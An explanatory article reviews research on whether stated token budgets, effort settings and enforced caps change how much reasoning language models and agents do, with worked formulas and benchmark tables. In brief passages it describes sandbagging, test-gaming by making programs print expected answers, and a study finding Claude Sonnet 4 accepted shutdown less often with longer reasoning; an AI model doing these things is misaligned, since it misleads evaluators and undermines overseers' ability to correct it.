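# Do stated effort budgets change how much work language models do?

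## How a budget reaches a model, and how effort is measured

An effort budget is a statement or setting that indicates how much work a language model should put into a task. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, reads text and continues it. People can give a model a budget by asking for an answer in under 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), telling a coding assistant to keep improving a program for an hour, choosing "low" or "high" from a menu, or remarking that a problem is very hard.

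Computation costs money and takes time, so the people paying for it want some control over it. Budgets also matter to people who test models, because a model that stops early will look weaker than it is. Evaluators' efforts to get a model to perform at its best are called elicitation. There are two separate questions about budgets: whether a stated budget changes how much work a model does, and whether extra work improves the result.

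### From tokens to work

Software first splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a number. The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a likely one and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A 200-token response therefore takes 200 passes through the model, according to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic.

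Reasoning models write text before they answer. In its developer guide, OpenAI calls the units of this text reasoning tokens and says a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Users of its API pay for these tokens but do not see them.

An agent is a model that works in repeated steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. In each step, the model requests a command, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The harness also ends the run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents keep to requested working times, uses "agent" for the model and its harness together.

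Generating more tokens lets a model do more computation in sequence. A model has a fixed number of layers, and in one pass information can move only through those layers. A longer input adds parallel computation but no more layers. Suppose a model has to apply a list of a hundred rearrangements, in order, to five numbered cups in a row. If it writes down the new order after each rearrangement, it has one small update to make at a time, whereas giving the final order at once would require fitting a hundred dependent updates into its fixed number of layers.

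He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, study puzzles of this type mathematically. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that if a model's written reasoning is replaced with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler tokens, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling, however it was trained. For the hardest of these puzzles, the ceiling is no better than guessing once the list is long enough. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model that writes T intermediate steps can carry out T computations in series. Without those steps, the model's depth limits how many it can carry out.

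The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that a model can compute only slightly more if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory could, which is a clear new ability if standard conjectures about computation hold.

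All of this concerns what extra tokens make possible. A model can also spend a thousand tokens restating the question.

### No clock, and no exact counter

Nothing in this loop measures time. A language model "has no internal clock and can only infer time from context", as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, separate the time on the clock from what they call token time, the amount of text that has gone by. For text the model writes itself, the two are related by

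elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

At 0.02 seconds per token, 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds. To use the formula, a model would need its own speed and a count of its tokens. The formula can't measure the time between messages, because the model computes nothing then, and a user's reply may be identical whether it comes after ten seconds or a week. An agent can run a command that prints the time if the harness allows it, but the model has to initiate the check.

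Models also have trouble counting tokens. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) notes that models cannot reliably keep a word count internally, and offers a workaround. The model writes a numbered marker before each word, counting down from the target to zero, which keeps the count in the visible text. However, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, could read a rough estimate of a response's remaining length from the internal states of several small models. Such an estimate may be enough for a model to follow an instruction like "keep it short", but it is a poor basis for stopping at 4,000 tokens.

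### Three routes for a budget

A budget can act on a model as a stated budget, as an effort setting or as an enforced cap.

A stated budget is an amount of tokens, time or tool calls that is given in the text the model reads but not enforced. For example, *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the prompt "Let's think step by step" with "and use less than 50 tokens". A stated budget becomes a countdown when software updates the figure during the work to show the model how much is left. Anthropic offers developers a countdown of this kind and describes it in *Task budgets* as a "soft hint, not a hard cap".

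An effort setting is a control, usually with named levels such as "low" and "high", that a developer has trained the model to respond to. The levels do not stand for fixed numbers of tokens. Anthropic's documentation, *Effort*, describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Hallie, the setting affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues with a task before checking in with the user, as well as how much it reasons.

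According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company's system writes the effort value into the prompt, so it reaches the model as text, like a written instruction. But Anthropic has taught the model how to behave at each effort level, whereas the effect of "use less than 50 tokens" depends on the model's general habit of following instructions. For this reason Anthropic recommends effort as "a calibrated control rather than a wording-sensitive instruction". Anthropic also trains its models to follow the countdown, so a model's good response to a countdown is weak evidence about how it would treat a budget that a user made up.

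An enforced cap limits a model's output whether or not the model tries to stay within it. On Anthropic's models, the max_tokens parameter cuts a response off mid-stream. OpenAI warns that its equivalent can end a response before any visible answer appears, so the user pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. A cap the model does not know about cannot affect how it paces itself. If the model is told about the cap, it also has a stated budget, and an experimenter has to vary the two separately to find out which one shortened the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko separated them by putting the requested duration in the prompt and hiding the cutoff, which they set at twice the longest duration they requested for the task.

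A sum that Han and colleagues use as an illustration shows the difference. Peyton has a one-hour yoga class, a cooking class nine times as long, half an hour of cheese tasting, a museum tour half as long as the cooking class, and two hours of errands, and the task is to find the total number of hours. Suppose three runs of the same model each end with the single line "1 + 9 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 17".

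In one run, the user asked in the prompt for fewer than 50 tokens, and the model shortened its working to fit. In another, the user gave no number but chose low effort, and the model had learned in training to skip checking easy sums at that level. In the third, the model wrote the sum and was about to check it by going through the week day by day when a cap ended the response.

The three transcripts look alike, but the runs would respond differently to changes in the prompt or settings. Deleting the request for brevity would lengthen only the run that contained it, and raising the cap would lengthen only the run that hit the cap. Raising the effort setting from low to high might bring the check back in the low-effort run, or it might change little, because a model can use few tokens on an easy problem at any effort level.

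### Measuring effort

Researchers measure how much work a model did in several ways. The number of reasoning tokens is the closest measure of computation spent, but it includes repeated sentences as well as useful deductions. Two models may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For agents, much of the work happens in tools, so researchers count tool calls or steps. These can vary greatly in the work involved, from reading a three-line file to starting a program that runs all night. Harnesses also count steps differently, which complicates comparisons between agents in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open research problems.

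Users notice elapsed time, but it includes delays from slow servers and time spent waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe an agent that is given an hour, decides it has finished after ten minutes, and sleeps for the other fifty. Its elapsed time still matches the user's request. The share of the task attempted, such as the number of exam questions answered or required features started, shows whether a model skipped work altogether, but doesn't distinguish a serious attempt from a guess.

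None of these measures the quality of the result, which needs a grader. In the Peyton example, the answer is already right after one line, so further work can't make it more correct. On a harder problem, a model may spend hours on a mistaken approach. More work can also do harm. Hallie writes that Anthropic watches for "overthinking" during training because it makes the model less effective. Showing that a budget "worked" therefore requires measuring both the amount of work and the quality of the result.

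### The response slope

To compare models on very different tasks, it helps to ask how work changes in proportion to the request. Let R₁ and R₂ be two requested amounts of work, and W₁ and W₂ the amounts the model then does. The response slope is the change in the logarithm of work done divided by the change in the logarithm of work requested:

slope = (log W₂ − log W₁) / (log R₂ − log R₁)

Suppose a user asks for 1,000 tokens of reasoning and the model writes 3,000. The user then asks for 16,000, and the model writes 6,000. The request grew 16-fold and the work doubled, so the slope of work against request on logarithmic scales is log 2 / log 16, or 0.25. At that slope, doubling a request increases the work by only about 19 percent. A slope of 1 means work grows in proportion to the request, 0 means work does not change with the request, and a negative slope means the model does less when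 asked for more. With more than two requests, researchers fit a line through the logarithms.

The slope does not measure how close the model came to the amount requested. A model that always does three times what the user asked has a perfect slope of 1. The model in the example does three times the small request and three-eighths of the large one, but neither ratio can be worked out from its slope of 0.25.

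Mixing tasks can also produce a slope when requests have no effect. Suppose a model ignores the requested time and takes 10 minutes on an easy task and 100 on a hard one. If an experimenter requests 10 minutes for the easy task and 100 for the hard one, the combined data give a slope of 1. The experimenter can find the true slope, which is 0, only by varying the request on the same task.

### Why a model may do less than it could

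The economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing is the most useful one for thinking about when work stops. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, a threshold psychologists call an aspiration level. Taking the first offer that meets the threshold can be sensible even though the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, because offers may arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon soon named this satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), presented it as a way to reach good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation.

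If a language model stops at the first result that seems good enough, a larger budget should change little unless it also raises the model's threshold. Hallie describes the effort setting in much the same way, as controlling how thorough and certain the model must be before it considers a task done. A stated number of tokens or minutes doesn't by itself set such a standard, so a model may judge its result adequate and stop with budget left over.

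A model may finish quickly and score poorly for several reasons. It may satisfice, which means doing real work but stopping too soon. It may cut corners, meeting the visible test of success while skipping or faking work the task required, as when a model asked to repair a program makes it print the answers the tests expect. It may be unable to do the task however long it works. Or it may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A model that does less because its user chose "low" effort is following an instruction, not sandbagging, but its score may be just as poor, so evaluators need further tests to tell the two apart.

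## Asking for a number of reasoning tokens in the prompt

The simplest stated budget is a number of tokens written into the prompt. In 2024, Han and colleagues found that such a number could shorten answers by about two thirds. Researchers later found that reasoning models often missed the requested number by a wide margin. Both results can hold, since a budget can shorten answers even when the model misses it. The requested length can also affect the quality of answers, and on some tasks asking for more reasoning makes them worse.

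### Early savings on visible reasoning

Han and colleagues mostly tested models that write their reasoning as part of the visible answer. On the arithmetic problem about Peyton's week, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave a wrong total in 15 tokens when it answered directly. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", it gave the right total in 258 tokens. With a budget of 50 tokens added to that prompt, it used 86 tokens and was still right, but with a budget of 10 tokens, it used 157.

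So when the requested budget grew fivefold, the model's work fell by almost half, a response slope of about −0.37. Han and colleagues call this effect "token elasticity" and also saw it on college-level problems, with both GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese model Yi-lightning. They think a model that can't meet a very tight limit ignores it and answers as it usually would. That is plausible, but their only evidence is the lengths of the outputs.

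A useful budget has to fit the question. When the researchers know the right answer, they search for a good budget by starting from the length of the model's ordinary answer and halving it repeatedly until the model gets the question wrong or the token count stops falling. This assumes that the model will also answer correctly with any budget above the smallest workable one, which held for 91 percent of the problems they checked from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For new questions, they first have the model estimate the minimum number of tokens needed for a complete and accurate answer, then put that estimate into the prompt as the budget.

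Across six sets of maths questions, the two-step method cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8 to 81.0 percent. Cost fell by 59 percent, a little less than output did, because users also pay for input tokens. On the easier GSM8K questions, output fell from 318 tokens to 77 and accuracy rose by three points, to 84.5 percent. On harder, college-level problems, output fell from 676 tokens to 260 and accuracy fell from 78 to 70 percent. The larger GPT-4o's output on the same college problems fell by 70 percent, and its accuracy fell by four points.

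Han and colleagues suggest that models learn to write more than a problem needs because the human raters whose preferences developers use in training favour detailed responses. The 258-token answer about Peyton, for example, restates each activity and gives a total for every day before adding anything up. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) compares its own approach with Han and colleagues' method and with a prompt that allows at most five words per reasoning step.

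### Token budgets for reasoning models

Reasoning models follow stated budgets less closely. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave token budgets to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. R1 frequently exceeded the budget, often by a large amount, and its results did not improve in proportion to the extra tokens. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that R1 cannot regulate the length of its reasoning, and note that DeepSeek had not trained it to do so.

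In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to keep its reasoning on GSM8K problems under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Verma repeated the test with five random seeds and ran it on a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Tokens requested | Mean tokens used | Difference from request | Accuracy |
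|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, the response slope from the smallest request to the largest is

slope = (log 735 − log 433) / (log 1,024 − log 256) ≈ 0.38

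so doubling the request raised the work by about 30 percent. A line fitted through all three points has the same slope, because the requests are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The response was much stronger at the low end, though. The slope was 0.62 between 256 and 512 tokens and only 0.14 between 512 and 1,024. For the larger model the overall slope was 0.25, with little difference between the two halves.

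The weak response at the high end is consistent with following the prompt, which set only a maximum. A model that uses 735 tokens when it may use up to 1,024 has stayed within the limit. Even a model that always did so would have a slope of 0 once the limit was higher than it needed. Qwen3-8B failed at the low end, where 82.5 percent of its answers went over the 256-token limit.

Verma concludes that the request was useless, since a bigger budget did not raise accuracy and a smaller one did not reliably reduce cost. The table supports the claim about accuracy, as the differences are within the variation between seeds. The claim about cost is too strong, because lowering the request from 1,024 tokens to 256 cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 41 percent with no measurable loss of accuracy. Asking for fewer tokens could therefore lower someone's bill, though it can't be relied on to keep responses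 under 256 tokens. Enforcing the limit can reduce accuracy far more. When Verma cut Qwen3-8B off at 256 tokens in a separate run, every response hit the cap and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

Results are similar for programming tasks. According to *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), the wording of a prompt can influence how long a model reasons, but models do not reliably stay within even an explicit token budget.

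Some software lets users enter a number of reasoning tokens as a setting instead of writing it in the prompt, and that number may never reach the model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that requested ceilings of up to 8,192 tokens through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to models from several developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens at every ceiling above zero. OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level, so the gateway had in effect converted three different numbers into one level. R1 and a Qwen3 model averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting, including zero, and 79 percent of R1's calls exceeded the ceiling when it was 1,024 tokens. The gateway's documentation does not explain what the companies hosting those two models do with the ceiling, so the models' similar token use across settings could mean that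 they received the ceiling but did not follow it, or that it never reached them.

### Why the early and later results differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Han and colleagues compared answers written under a budget with answers written without one, and found large reductions in token use. Verma compared the tokens used with the tokens requested, and found large misses. The same model can write much less when given a budget and still miss it by a wide margin. In the Peyton example, GPT-4o-mini wrote 86 tokens on a budget of 50, an overshoot of 72 percent, close to Qwen3-8B's average of 69 percent at its smallest budget. One answer can't establish how GPT-4o-mini behaves in general, but it shows that an early success could miss its budget as badly as a later failure.

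The models also differed. When Han and colleagues asked for a direct answer to college-level problems, GPT-4o-mini used 5 tokens and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini used 602, presumably because o3-mini still reasoned out of sight before answering. Step-by-step prompting raised o3-mini's use to 1,164 tokens. The two-step budget method reduced it to 678, slightly more than for a direct answer, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 97 percent.

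Training probably explains this floor. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by rewarding correct answers in the right format, and its responses grew longer as its performance improved. Long reasoning helped the model earn this reward, which didn't depend on keeping to a requested length. Much of GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step text was explanation for the reader, which a model can cut with less harm to its answers. Developers can also reward a model for keeping to a requested length. Marjanović and colleagues did this in a small trial, but their trained models lost some accuracy.

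Difficulty also matters, because a competition problem may need many dependent steps, and a model whose budget is too small for them must either exceed it or guess. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced models to reason for set lengths and found that accuracy on AIME problems rose until about 12,000 tokens, then dipped. But difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because Han and colleagues and Verma both used GSM8K. On that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77 tokens under its own estimated budgets, while Qwen3-8B never averaged fewer than 433.

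Most of these results are consistent with a model having a usual length for a given problem, and a budget below that length shortening the work only part of the way to the budget. Suppose a model normally uses 700 tokens on a problem. A request for at most 5,000 tokens would change nothing, a request for 300 might reduce its use to 450, and a request for 10 might have no effect or even backfire. The same model would therefore show a slope near 0 in an experiment that compared only large budgets, but a clearly positive slope in one that compared moderate budgets. Running the model without a budget first would show its usual length. Verma's test did not include such a run, so the usual length of Qwen3-8B on those problems is a guess, probably somewhat above 700 tokens.

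### When asking for more reasoning lowers accuracy

On GSM8K, the size of the budget made little difference to Qwen3's accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning does harm. In one task, the prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements such as probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. The researchers wrote 2,500 of these questions and another 2,500 with irrelevant code. They also had models predict students' grades from habits such as study and sleep, and solve 200 logic puzzles in which many clues together determine who has which property.

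In the prompted-budget set-up, the prompt gives the model an approximate token budget, adds a phrase such as "think harder", and includes an instruction in capital letters to use all the tokens. This makes the number a target, whereas Verma's prompt set a maximum. Asking for more tokens produced longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest. OpenAI's models received low, medium and high effort settings instead of numbers, so their results are not evidence about stated token budgets.

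As Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, reasoned for longer in this set-up, its accuracy on the fruit questions fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. Accuracy fell to about 80 percent when the distraction was computer code. The reasoning text showed models focusing on the irrelevant details, considering the simple answer, then returning to the details. On the grades task, longer reasoning made Opus 4's predictions depend less on hours of study, the best predictor of grades, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it the habits and grades of a few other students largely fixed this.

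Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, instead did better on the fruit questions with a little reasoning than with none, and then levelled off. Some of Claude's decline may come from reasoning at all rather than reasoning longer. At a budget of zero, the researchers switched off Claude's thinking mode and used a different prompt, so the step from zero to the smallest budget changed several things at once.

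Gema and colleagues also studied natural variation in response length, using prompts that mentioned no budget. They collected five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. This keeps the difficulty of the question constant, but it can't show what a request for more reasoning would do, because a response may be long when the model has already made a mistake and is trying to correct it.

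Natural variation in response length can mislead about the effect of requesting longer reasoning. On the logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their naturally longer responses, but when the researchers requested longer reasoning, accuracy rose overall for the three Claude models, though it dipped along the way for two of them. On the fruit questions with five distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest natural responses to 30 percent in its longest, but no such fall appeared when the researchers varied the requested budget.

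When models were told that they did not need to use the whole budget, the Claude 4 models lost less accuracy on the grades task. Claude models still did worse on the fruit questions as their reasoning grew longer.

Longer reasoning can change the opinions a model expresses as well as its factual answers. On 953 questions about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning grew longer. Testing it at only one budget would have missed this change. R1's share stayed at about 71 or 72 percent, and results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

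Gema and colleagues found these drops on questions built to tempt models into mistakes. On ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, they found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning, which agrees with Verma's flat scores. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the drops are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026, though the distinction between requested and natural length applies to any model.

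### Questions with no determinate answer

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether instructions to reason do more harm when a question can't be settled. Seven models answered 45 questions under five instructions, five times each, for 7,875 responses. Thirty-one of the questions had no determinate answer. A typical one asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30 percent of all African trade by 2030, and the model scores a point only if it chooses "cannot be determined". The other 14 questions were multiplications and probability calculations with definite answers.

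The instructions requested steps instead of tokens, and the models wrote those steps in their visible answers. Accuracy on the indeterminate questions fell with each instruction:

| Instruction | Accuracy on indeterminate questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 64.7% |
| About fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Step by step, no length given | 62.1% |

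On the questions with definite answers, accuracy was 83.7 percent for direct answers and, on average, less than two points lower with reasoning. Bogdan argues that when a model cannot reliably judge its own evidence, each further reasoning step tends to turn weak considerations into a confident answer.

The table is decent evidence that asking a model to reason makes it less willing to leave a question open, but weak evidence that the amount of reasoning requested matters much after that. Of the 15-point fall, 10.6 points came between answering directly and reasoning in at most three steps. Going from three steps to fifteen lowered the score by only another 2.1 points, and the lowest score came from the instruction that named no length.

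The scores also call for some caution because they measure how often models decline to commit, which is the right response to some of these questions and arguably too cautious for others. One sample question is whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force of physics by 2035. A model that answers "no" gets no credit, though that is a reasonable forecast.

Bogdan's data have the same problem as the logic puzzles, but in the opposite direction. On the indeterminate questions, longer reasoning seemed to help when measured by the number of steps the models wrote. When Bogdan used only the differences in length that came from the assigned instructions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy. The two results can differ because the number of steps a model writes depends partly on how the attempt is going, while the instruction is fixed before the attempt starts.

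The effect also varied widely between models. Three models from the older Qwen2.5 family showed it clearly. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were in the same direction, but their uncertainty ranges included zero, and the estimate for the smallest model, Phi-3.5, was in the opposite direction. When Bogdan let the effect of reasoning vary by question in a planned check, the probability that reasoning did more harm on indeterminate questions was 93.5 percent, just short of the 95 percent threshold set in advance for the main test.

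## Effort levels that models are trained to follow, and limits imposed from outside

DeepSeek never trained R1 to keep to a token budget, and R1 often overran the budgets researchers gave it. Developers can train a model to keep to a budget, usually through reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Alternatively, the software that runs the model can enforce a limit.

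### A reward that depends on the requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started with a small maths model that already reasoned at length. To each training problem they added the sentence "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They scored each response with

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens used|

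Suppose the model writes four responses to one problem. Their rewards depend on the number in the prompt:

| Response | Reward if the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens | Reward if it asks for 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.6 | 0 |

The training method compares each response's reward with the average for its group, which is 0.2 in both columns. When the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, the short correct response scores far above average and becomes much more likely, while the long correct one becomes only slightly more likely. When the prompt asks for 3,000, the long one gets the larger increase. The problem is the same in both cases, so the model can reliably earn the top reward only if it adjusts the length of its response to the number in the prompt.

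The factor 0.0003 is the penalty for each token by which an answer's length misses the target. A miss of about 3,333 tokens cancels all the credit for a correct answer, and with a larger miss, a correct answer scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model for 700 steps to follow length requests, then asked it for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On maths problems its average length was within about 3 percent of the request, so the response slope was close to 1. Verma's Qwen3-8B, which was given a budget in the prompt but not trained to follow it, had a slope of 0.38.

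The 3 percent figure understates the error because responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18 percent. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10 percent but slightly lowered accuracy at the longest lengths. The model also followed length requests less closely outside mathematics. It missed by an average of 21 percent on general reasoning questions and 41 percent on general knowledge questions, where it tended to miss large requests because the questions needed little reasoning.

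Following the requested length lowered accuracy by about one point compared with a version of the same model trained without length requests. A variant, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a ceiling. Its reward is zero for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct answer exactly at the limit, and more for a correct answer below it. L1-Max matched the unconstrained model's accuracy and often outperformed the exact-length version with as few as half the tokens.

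Accuracy rose with the requested length. On one problem, the exact-length model had to add 104,976 and 186,624 near the end. It got the sum wrong and answered 625.6 when asked for 512 tokens, but added correctly and reached the right answer, 540, when asked for 3,600. It used words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as often in its 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones.

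### Markers inserted during the reasoning

L1 is given its budget once and then has to keep track of its own length. In *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), software inserts eight special tokens into the model's reasoning, spaced at eighths of the budget, to signal how much is left. The model had to learn what these tokens meant, so the researchers first trained it to imitate 41,000 worked solutions that already contained them, then used reinforcement learning.

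Their reward gives 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. For a budget of B tokens and a response of L tokens, the length part is 0.15 multiplied by

max(1 − γ × ((B − L) / B)², 0)

where γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for those over it. With a budget of 4,000, a correct, properly formatted solution of 3,000 tokens earns 0.99. A solution of 5,000 tokens is equally far from the budget but earns only 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens earns 0.30, so among properly formatted responses a correct answer always beats a wrong one, which is not true of L1's exact-length reward.

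Wen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn, then on a mixture, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The share of responses that ended within 2,000 tokens rose from 47 percent after the first stage to 87 percent after the 2,000-token stage, then fell to 80 percent after the mixture. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the final model finished within the limit on 95 percent of problems. The version with eight markers did better than versions with none or with one every 50 tokens.

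Training the model to pace itself better made little difference to its accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems. With 10,000 tokens allowed, the original model scored 28.88 percent and the trained one 28.90 percent.

### Budgets that an agent spends over many steps

An agent has to divide one budget among many actions. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing Python. Each model had a budget of steps, tokens or API calls (requests to the apps), and its input at every turn showed the total and the amount remaining.

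Before this training, the models used that information poorly. Given a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37 percent of tasks within it, and the smaller one completed 19 percent.

The most informative comparison is with a control model that was given the same budget text throughout training but was rewarded for completing the task, regardless of the resources it used. Its resource use hardly varied with the stated budget. When the reward also depended on the budget, models generally used more steps and tokens when they were allowed more, but their number of API calls depended mainly on the task's difficulty.

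The 9-billion-parameter budget-trained models also made more API calls per step when they had fewer steps available. They made about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The control made about one call per step at every budget.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-dependent rewards. One of the simplest, Gate, gives 1 for success within the budget and 0 for anything else. Across eight experiments, its success rate within budget averaged 3.3 percentage points below the best method at each budget. A version that gave −1 for going over budget generally kept models within budget most often, but its success rate within budget averaged 6.0 points below the best method, perhaps because the models became too cautious near the limit.

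Stopping training runs at the budget did even worse, with a shortfall of 7.6 points. Under Gate, a run that goes over budget continues but gets no reward. If another attempt at the same task succeeds, training then makes all the actions in the over-budget run less likely, including those after the limit. When the software stops a run at the limit, there are no later actions for training to discourage.

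The gains from the better rewards carried over to step and API-call budgets that the models had not seen in training and, without retraining, to ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. But Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment and type of resource, so they did not show that one model can learn to manage several kinds of budget.

### Named levels in products

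OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models take their effort setting as text. A developer writes "Reasoning: low", "medium" or "high" in the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the user's. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained the models to support these three levels, and a higher level lengthens their reasoning on average. The gain in accuracy for the larger model depends heavily on the test:

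| Test of gpt-oss-120b | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths, no tools) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, no tools) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench Consensus (health conversations) | 90.6% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

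The amount of reasoning also depends on the test. In *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium on questions that test for social bias, and at least half of its low-effort responses contained no reasoning. On AIME problems, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens. Within a single test, the benefit of high effort can depend on difficulty. On the hardest third of 160 puzzles in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-20b scored 69.2 percent at high effort and 53.8 percent at low. On the easiest third, high effort gave no advantage.

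OpenAI's model card does not describe the reward used to train its effort levels. According to a summary by Lamb and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trained a separate expert model for each effort level, with a reward that drops sharply once the model exceeds its budget. The developers then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all the experts.

When Anthropic's effort parameter is set low, Claude reads fewer files and runs fewer checks. According to Hallie, it also tends to ask the user for missing context instead of using tokens to look for it. She advises raising the effort if Claude skipped a file, did not run the tests or gave up partway through, and choosing a more capable model if Claude had everything it needed, clearly tried and still failed.

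### What higher effort buys

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on large company data tasks, reports scores by effort level for models from the second half of 2026. Each average covers only the tasks a model completed at every level it offers. A dash marks a level the model doesn't offer.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
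| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |

The GPT-6 models scored higher with each increase in effort level. GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-6.1 Sol when both ran at the same level, but Sol at extra-high effort outscored Astra at high effort. Gemini and Qwen scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium, so the top setting does not always produce a model's best score.

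*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels on individual tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks for agents working in a terminal, all eight models tested failed at their highest effort level on some tasks they had solved at their lowest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved five new tasks when it went from high to extra-high effort, but failed eight it had solved before. Each agent attempted each task only once per level, and in a check with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them. The losses are therefore poor evidence that more effort makes a task harder for a model, but someone who runs a task once may still, by chance, get a failure at the higher setting.

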